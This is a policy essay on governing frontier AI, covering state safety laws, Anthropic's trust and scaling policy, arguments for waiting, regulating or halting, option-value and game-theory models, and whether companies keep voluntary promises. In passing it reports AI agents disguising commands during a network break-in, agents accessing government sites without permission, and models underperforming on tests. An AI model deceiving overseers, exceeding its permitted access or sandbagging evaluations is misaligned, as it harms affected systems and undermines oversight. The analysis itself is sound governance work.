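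It is less clear that the break-in would count as a "critical safety incident", although California's law was already in force. Both states use the same four-part definition. Two parts require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Some of the July agents disguised their commands, but the deception must also show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happened in an evaluation designed to produce it. OpenAI was testing for hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue either way.

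Illinois's audits are the biggest difference between the laws. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier Californian proposals would have required outside audits and a "kill switch", but legislators left both out of the final version. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require that they be read on the developer's premises and not copied. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

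The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements, including its own framework. Each developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so one with a weak framework could pass. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

These laws have a much more durable legal basis than Biden's order had, because a new governor can't cancel them with a signature. Illinois also requires large developers to pay a share of the responsible agency's administrative costs, which partly protects the agency from budget cuts. From 2028 the audits will give yearly work to a new group of specialist firms, which will probably lobby to keep the audits. The laws are also similar, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they set "a de facto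 national compliance standard", so a company would gain little from repeal in a single state.

Congress could undo all three at once through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It wanted states to keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, but said they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". Much of what the three laws require concerns development, including the frameworks, the protection of unreleased models and the reports on internal use, and those duties would be the most exposed. The White House framework was only a proposal, and an administration can't override a state statute just by announcing a policy.

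The administration also asked Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. It did propose a "minimally burdensome national standard", but if that standard lacked duties equivalent to the states' requirements, preemption would remove those requirements and leave mostly voluntary federal arrangements.

California and Illinois have offered a gentler way than preemption to move to federal rules. Each lets officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable substitute for state rules if its reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent. Illinois also requires equivalent outside audits. A developer can then comply with state law by following the federal standard, but if it chooses this option and falls short, it violates that law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable under state law, which preemption would prevent.

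### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, about six weeks before Biden signed his order. Its members can choose directors of the company, a power meant to stop commercial pressure from overriding Anthropic's stated mission. The trust has already lasted more than twice as long as the order.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows that the trust elects a majority of the board, its trustees may not directly hold company stock, and its power has no end date (Fortune, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, 2026). A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else. Outside shareholders will have almost no control.

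On paper, the trust is more durable than most public arrangements for frontier AI, because no election can remove it and it doesn't need a yearly appropriation. It is also somewhat independent of investors, because the trustees don't profit directly when the share price rises. However, its terms can be amended, and choosing directors is an indirect way to influence what a company trains or releases.

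Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is not a lasting institution in the sense used here, because it isn't public. Voters can't replace the trustees, and legislators can't give them new duties without passing a law that applies to the company. The trust has no authority over OpenAI, Google or any other developer, so if it made Anthropic delay a dangerous model, a competitor could release a similar one. A state inspectorate with the same legal protections could apply one rule to every developer in its territory.

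## Whether to wait, act now or stop first

A lasting institution is hard to remove even if its designers got it wrong, so it is risky to build one for a technology that nobody yet understands well. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British researcher David Collingridge described the problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

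Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 engineers could have redesigned the car with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen its effect on the air. Today the effects are well known, but so much else depends on cars that changing them is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds that control also becomes politically harder, because people and businesses adapt to a technology and those with an interest in keeping it then resist controls.

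The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review guided by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in governing AI. It makes no policy recommendations, but warns that acting on thin evidence could entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence could leave society exposed. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, and a major law typically takes years.

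Governments could wait for better evidence, govern AI while companies continue to develop it, or halt development until suitable institutions exist.

### Waiting for better evidence

Some American politicians want to let the AI industry regulate itself for now. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis wanted companies to work out how to regulate themselves first, after which Congress could codify some of their rules.

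Johnson thought fears of extinction were overstated, and Tillis thought industry should lead, so neither man was really arguing about evidence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, better supports the evidential case for waiting, although they don't conclude that governments should wait.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe. A car insurer can estimate risk from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable past events and no precise model, so they rely on personal judgment. Their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable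 people can reject.

They also worry that regulators will fix their categories too early. For instance, a law might label insurance or hiring "high-risk" and apply the same rules to software that decides who gets a job and software that only reads scanned application forms.

The history of encryption supports waiting. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Early control would have been a serious mistake, but the government could correct it, so the episode is weaker evidence that bad rules become permanent.

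These points justify waiting only if good evidence will arrive before serious harm does and legislators will still be able to act on it. Both conditions are doubtful. Bengio and colleagues found that tests before release don't reliably predict how models behave in use, and that some models in experiments have performed worse on tests than they could have. Companies also hold much of the relevant information and often have commercial reasons to keep it private. The public learned what OpenAI's unreleased research model could do only after the model had helped break into Hugging Face.

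Waiting doesn't produce much evidence by itself. Somebody has to collect incident reports, study how criminals use AI and protect researchers who test models without permission. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend "evidence-seeking policies", some of which would need new regulation.

### Governing while development continues

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should prepare to regulate before they decide how much to regulate. Their case rests on five assumptions:

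- AI that transforms society could plausibly arrive in the next ten years or so.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
- Nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
- It will eventually need some governance because it has both civilian and military uses.
- Governments need a long time to build the capacity to govern it well.

Lead time matters most in deciding whether to wait. The states' experience suggests that a government can't safely wait until it needs experts and secure reporting, because it would take more than a month to hire the experts and set up the reporting. In Illinois, the audit requirement takes effect about a year and a half after the governor signed the law.

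Winter and Bullock want governments to require reports from frontier developers, protect whistleblowers, share information with allies, build up testing capacity and write definitions that officials can update without a new statute. They also want voluntary standards for protecting model weights. They expect the burden on companies to be negligible and taxpayers to pay most of the cost. This is plausible for whistleblower protection but harder to accept for mandatory testing, which they include among the options, because a test that can delay a release could be very expensive for the company.

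Winter and Bullock also argue that, with stakes this high, almost anything a government can do to improve the odds even slightly is worth doing. That reasoning would also justify a halt, if its supporters are right that it would improve the odds a great deal. Yet Winter and Bullock reject strict precaution because it might stifle innovation or push development into countries with less oversight.

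Collingridge gave similar advice, to "keep your future options open" and prefer decisions that are cheap to correct, but he admitted that flexibility is expensive. Croy objected that if nobody can predict a technology's effects, nobody can tell how much flexibility is worth paying for. A government can't spend its whole budget on detecting and correcting errors that may turn out to be trivial. Croy's answer was that people have partial knowledge of most technologies, so some prediction is possible. That fits AI hacking, where testers can measure a trend, although the UK institute had to revise its estimate sharply within three months.

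In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling argue that researchers have neglected Collingridge's other remedies. One was to avoid depending on any single technology. A system of many small units leaves more choices open than one with a few large, specialised ones. Frontier AI has developed in the opposite direction, with a few models underlying products in many industries.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. Many of the measures they recommend are "no regret" policies, which would help whether AI proves to be an ordinary technology or something much more dangerous. These include early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, more technical expertise in government and better defences for hospitals and power grids. They would also cautiously promote competition and open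 models, though they accept that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose most attempts to restrict who can have powerful AI. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the methods for building AI are widely known and get cheaper every year. If governments rely on restricting access, they may neglect other defences and be unprepared when the restrictions fail. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who didn't cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't rule out such measures but want a stronger justification for them.

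Recent hacking results support part of Kapoor and Narayanan's view. The attacks that British officials saw in autumn 2026 used known weaknesses, which better maintenance would have fixed. The pair also point out that software has been better than people at finding certain flaws for years, and that defenders adapted. But those older tools found individual flaws, while GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a whole hardened network without human help, so defenders' past adaptation is now a less reliable guide to how they will cope. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience needs.

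In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Two months later, in *Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation with risk assessments, compulsory testing and outside evaluators inside each company. It would also limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI, by making them wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to make its successors more capable. Anthropic said it would voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

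Amodei still regards a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. The company he runs would lose a great deal in a pause, but that doesn't settle whether he is right.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much time these measures would gain, using a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Eli Lifland works. In the model, the 60-to-90-day rule delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait throughout the same period delays them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but if they are even roughly right,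 the proposed waiting period would provide much less time than it takes to pass a law.

### Halting development first

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Amodei would slow the car down, while Häggström would stop it. The comparison leaves out competitors, which are the main reason Amodei gives for not stopping.

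The most detailed plan for stopping everyone is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to prevent anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so. Their argument has roughly five steps:

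1. Companies might build such an AI soon, and nobody can reliably predict when.
2. Nobody knows how to make it safe, and a mistake could kill everyone.
3. Dangerous abilities may appear without warning, so governments that wait for clear signs will probably stop too late.
4. A halt becomes harder to enforce each year, as chips spread and training methods improve.
5. The United States and China could lead an effective worldwide halt if their leaders understood the danger.

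The claim about danger rests partly on expert opinion. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that such numbers have no sound basis. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance would be unacceptable, and that other industries, such as nuclear power, take strict precautions against far smaller risks. This argument is strong only if 10% is about right, because someone who puts the risk at one in a million can accept the principle and still reject the halt.

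Their point about warning is better supported, because tests miss abilities and companies may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it. Scher and colleagues also note that a halt on training is much easier to enforce before a dangerous model exists. Afterwards, governments would also have to control how people run the model. Models that are dangerous for hacking may already exist, and a ban on large training runs would not remove them.

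The draft treaty would ban training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Training with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would require approval and monitoring. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent in other AI chips, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

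Governments would also have to restrict some research, which Scher and colleagues describe as normally a bad idea. Otherwise, a limit on computing would fail fairly quickly. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would need fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, so a developer could train it without approval.

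The halt could last for decades, but it would still be interim in the sense used here. It might end once researchers had solved safety problems consistently for several years and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. A globally monitored development project could then take over. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open. Any condition that requires experts to agree could be very hard to meet, given how much they disagree now.

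Miotti and Wasil (2023) had already proposed a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in *Taking control*. They objected that under companies' voluntary policies, development continues until a test shows that a model is dangerous. In nuclear power and other high-risk industries, a company normally has to show that its plans are safe before it goes ahead. When evidence is thin, neither side can prove its case, so the default largely decides the outcome.

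Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would give up useful AI and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create powers that governments could abuse. But they think uncontrolled development would concentrate power even more. They accept the part of Amodei's objection that says the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. They disagree with him about whether China might agree to stop too. Lifland would pause American research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly only if negotiations failed.

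A practical problem with "halt until institutions exist" is that governments would have to create an institution before the halt could begin. To enforce this treaty, they would need inspectors, a register of chips, a technical body and a council to settle disputes, which together would be more demanding than any institution that now governs AI. A court could order a halt without such an institution, but generally only for the companies in the lawsuit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for a full agreement doesn't exist, and suggest building up to it in stages.

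### Option value

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions that can't be undone, such as building on wild land. They showed that people who compare only the average results of building and preserving will build too readily. Preserving the land has an extra benefit, because the owner can still build after learning more. Economists call this benefit option value.

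Suppose building on a wetland is worth 20, while preserving it is worth either nothing or 30, with equal odds. A study will show which by next year. Preservation is worth 15 on average, so building looks better now. But an owner who waits can build if preservation proves worthless and preserve the wetland if preservation is worth 30, which gives an average of 25. If the delay causes no loss, waiting is worth 5 more than building now.

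All three camps can use this reasoning because they disagree about which decision is irreversible. People who want to wait fear being stuck with a bad law. Winter and Bullock fear losing the time governments could have used to prepare, and Scher and colleagues fear a superintelligence that nobody can switch off.

Some of these outcomes are easier to reverse than others. Governments can repeal a law or close an agency, though with difficulty. Nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them, and extinction is final. So if the harms were equally likely and equally large, option value would favour more caution about releasing models than about passing laws. But delay can also do permanent harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

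### A worked example

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the timing depends on the risk. Suppose AI has a probability *p* of causing a harm of 100 in the next period. A government can prevent this harm by building an institution now, at a cost of 10.

If the government waits, it pays nothing unless the danger appears. If the danger does appear, the government suffers the harm of 100 and then pays 10 for the institution to prevent further harm. The average loss from waiting is therefore 110*p*.

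The government could also pay 2 for an interim safeguard that halves the harm, and build the institution only if the danger appears. With probability *p* the danger appears, and the government also suffers a harm of 50 and pays 10 for the institution. The average cost is therefore 2 + 60*p*.

Waiting and the safeguard cost the same when 110*p* = 2 + 60*p*, which gives *p* = 0.04. The safeguard and building now cost the same when 2 + 60*p* = 10, which gives *p* of about 0.13. So waiting is cheapest if the risk is below 4%, the safeguard between 4% and about 13%, and building now above that.

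So far, we have assumed that the safeguard doesn't affect whether the institution follows. In practice, it might make the institution less likely, because legislators might decide that the problem was under control or companies might argue that they had already done enough. Let *d* be the probability that the safeguard blocks the institution even after the danger has appeared. If that happens, there is a further harm of 50 in the following period.

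If the danger appears, the government first suffers a harm of 50. It then either builds the institution for 10, with probability 1 − *d*, or suffers another harm of 50, with probability *d*. The average total is 50 + 10(1 − *d*) + 50*d* = 60 + 40*d*, so the average cost of starting with the safeguard becomes 2 + *p*(60 + 40*d*).

| Probability of harm (*p*) | Wait | Build now | Safeguard first, *d* = 0 | Safeguard first, *d* = 0.5 |
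| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 2.2 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.04 | 4.4 | 10 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| 0.10 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 22 | 10 | 14 | 18 |

At a 10% risk, a safeguard that never blocks the institution saves 2 compared with building now. If it has an even chance of blocking the institution, the saving disappears, and the range of risks where the safeguard is cheapest shrinks from 4–13% to about 7–10%. If *d* is above 0.7, the safeguard isn't the cheapest choice at any level of risk.

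Crowding out therefore matters most at moderate risk. When the risk is below 8%, the safeguard is better than building the institution now, even if it is certain to block the institution later, although waiting may be better still. At high risk, the government should build the institution now regardless of crowding out.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the institution will be a good one, but people who want to wait worry mainly that legislators who act early will write bad rules. If that is likely, building now carries an extra expected loss, which can change which option is better. Suppose this loss is 5 on average, and that legislators who wait for the danger to appear avoid the mistake. With no crowding out, the safeguard would then still have a lower expected loss than building now up to a risk of about 22%.

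The model also assumes that a government which waits will recognise the danger and build the institution promptly. Winter and Bullock doubt this. The model treats *p* as fixed, but Amodei objects to thinking of AI risk as a roll of the dice, because developers and governments can change the odds.

A halt would never make sense in this model, because an institution built now prevents all of the harm. Supporters of a halt would reject that assumption. Suppose the institution isn't ready in time and prevents only half of the harm, and that a halt costing another 30 would prevent the rest. With a harm of 100, the halt is worth its cost only if *p* is above 60%. That threshold falls to 0.6% with a harm of 10,000. The argument for a halt thus depends heavily on how bad the worst case is and on whether a halt would prevent it.

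This analysis also leaves out the benefits of AI. Counting them would strengthen the case against a halt, and against any institution that slowed useful products. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody can reliably measure the benefits that people lose when policies restrict AI.

The most serious gap is that nobody knows the risk, *p*. In the basic model, the best choice changes from waiting to building now as *p* rises from 4% to 13%, just over a threefold increase. Experts' estimates differ by far more than that. The surveys don't measure *p* either, because their questions are generally about eventual catastrophe from much more advanced AI, not harm in the next few years.

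A government can decide without a probability by asking how much worse each choice could turn out than the best choice in hindsight. Without crowding out, a government that builds now wastes at most 10, if no danger appears. If the danger does appear, a government that started with the safeguard loses 52 more than it would have by building now, and one that waited loses 100 more. Building now is therefore the best choice by this test. But the test gives a remote danger as much weight as a likely one, so it would also justify an institution against almost any imaginable disaster. The result also depends on the quality of the early rules. If building too early could lead to mistakes with losses above 21, and later legislators would avoid them, starting with the safeguard is better.

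Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions proved wrong. Reporting requirements and independent testing come closest to meeting that standard. Winter and Bullock support both. Lifland, who wants a pause, supports the risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal. These measures would be useful during a halt and would help an undecided government learn how large the risk is. Several jurisdictions have begun to require some of them, though Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the requirements were too new for anyone to know how useful they would be.

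## Whether companies keep voluntary safety promises

The worked example assumed an interim safeguard that halves the harm. Most interim safeguards for frontier AI are company promises. A promise reduces harm only if the company keeps it and would have acted differently without it. The evidence on whether companies keep their promises is patchy, and there is almost no evidence on whether they would have acted differently without them.

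### Scores on the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. Because the eight commitments are vague, the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point for each indicator that its own published material showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on about 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

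The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fit the promises better. If so, the companies' good behaviour may owe more to their existing practices than to the commitments.

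Every company published information about what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of about 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (One passage in the article gives 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores can't average more than 17%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a documented arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

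The study counts only what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, and only one of the eight promises required them to publish anything. A company might protect its model weights well but not say how, to avoid helping thieves. The 17% score therefore measures public evidence of security, which may be quite different from actual security. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the eight companies that scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because such rewards work only if outsiders know about them.

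Other choices made the scores more generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did things that worked against the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected. The true compliance rate could therefore be higher or lower than 53%. The study also didn't compare the companies with similar ones that hadn't signed, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anything.

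### Grades for frameworks and companies

Many companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. This method measures how much a company has promised, so a company that ignored its own excellent framework could still score well.

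The AI Safety Index grades AI companies on both their promises and their conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the index and recruits outside experts to assign the grades. For the December 2025 edition, the experts relied on public material and on survey answers from five of the eight companies, according to Fortune (2025). All eight got a D or an F for "existential safety", which covers their plans for controlling AI that is smarter than people.

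No company scored above a C+ in the next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. Three of the nine companies failed: DeepSeek of China, Mistral of France and xAI. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI's Elon Musk signed the White House accord that September.

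The grades depend on the judgment of experts whom an advocacy group chose, and a different panel might have given higher grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. That finding is easier to check, because anyone can compare successive versions of the companies' own documents.

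### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out "AI Safety Levels", each with protections Anthropic had to have in place before training or releasing models above a certain level of danger. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. By July 2026 the company had revised the policy eight times. The table draws on the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

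| Version | Date | Notable change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Requires a pause if protections lag behind capabilities |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Keeps that rule, but allows six months between full rounds of testing instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for each safety level one level ahead |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Stops requiring the third level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
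| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaces the unconditional duty to pause with public goals, risk reports and advice for the whole industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks it should |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons |
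| 3.4 | July 2026 | Guarantees the full risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that neither lapse had made its models much more dangerous, which is plausible. It responded in part by allowing itself more time between tests. The disclosure reflects well on the company, but outsiders would have struggled to discover the lapses.

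*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, calls version 3.0 the most significant update to the policy so far. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation for the change.

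Anthropic still makes two firm commitments to delay, both for models that could replace its whole research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it is clearly ahead in building such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it could still continue when commercial pressure is greatest.

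The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he credited it for doing so openly. The new policy commits Anthropic to less, but outsiders can more easily check in some ways whether the company keeps its promises. Anthropic must publish regular risk reports, and about once a year an outside party reviews whether it followed its own procedures.

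Anthropic had always described the old policy as something it would revise, and it published each version, so it would be unfair to call the replacement a violation. Even so, the duty to pause gave the public little protection, because the company could remove it before ever having to pause.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

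Fortune (2025) reported that critics immediately objected to the clause. The conditions are sensible, and the promised public announcement would at least let others challenge the decision. But OpenAI alone judges whether it has met the conditions. The clause could also apply soon if open-weight models catch up with OpenAI's July agents, as the company expects, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. One careless release anywhere could then give OpenAI grounds to relax its rules.

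### Warnings inside OpenAI

Whether a company follows its written policy also depends on what managers do when safety work threatens a deadline. On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned senior executives months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to Business Standard's reprint, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the employees wrote in emails that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

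OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and acts promptly when outside researchers report flaws. He also acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve faster, according to Yang Liang's account for the Chinese site DoNews (2026). Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and the company's head of information security made most day-to-day security decisions.

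The employees were anonymous, but the reporters saw the messages, so the exchange probably took place. It suggests that staff who see a danger can't rely on executives to delay a launch. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke a particular promise, since the 2023 red-teaming commitment didn't cover unreleased models. Two weeks before the reporters' article, OpenAI had disclosed six more safety incidents and started a new process for reporting problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

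A process of that kind works only if people feel safe using it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that OpenAI had abruptly fired all three of them from its safety and alignment staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The three argued that the company had punished conduct it had considered normal a month earlier, and that colleagues were now afraid to speak. This is one side of an employment dispute. But if they are right that colleagues are afraid, the public will hear less about future problems, because much of what it knows about safety at OpenAI has come from staff.

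### Pauses and withheld models

OpenAI has also stopped work or held back products for safety reasons. It paused some training on 18 August 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026) and moved resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). In late September it paused training of its most advanced models after its agents, among other things, accessed government websites without permission. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described this as the second pause in three months.

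Days later, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more persistent than its predecessor in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reported that the model had failed safety tests, including tests of honesty.

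These decisions count in favour of voluntary restraint, because no regulator ordered them and delaying a model costs money. But OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to look careful at the time. It had just been through a public scandal, and it announced the delay the day before the White House event. It was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that the company had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription to preserve capacity. Pausing training can free chips for paying customers, so the pause may have cost OpenAI less than it would have in an ordinary month.

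The restraint was also fairly brief. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its next model, on 17 November, seven weeks after it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. In 2019, when it had far fewer competitors, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 for about nine months. The company said in September that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the decision entirely in its own hands.

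### A game between two companies

Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. A simple game shows why a company would want its rivals to pause too. Suppose two companies each choose between restraint, which means slowing down for safety, and racing. The payoffs are invented, with our company's listed first in each cell and its rival's second.

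| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We restrain | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| We race | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival restrains, our company gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Racing is better either way, so game theorists say it "dominates" restraint. The same reasoning applies to the rival, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both restrained. This is known as the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to restrain doesn't change the outcome unless breaking it lowers the payoff from racing.

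Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that races. Against a restrained rival, racing yields 4 − 2 = 2, while restraint yields 3. Against a racing rival, racing yields 2 − 2 = 0, while restraint yields 1. Restraint is therefore better whatever the rival does. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, because without a penalty a company gains exactly 1 by racing in either case. But the penalty also has to be likely. If inspectors catch only half of the companies that race, a penalty of 2 lowers the average payoff from racing by only 1, which leaves a company indifferent between racing and restraint.

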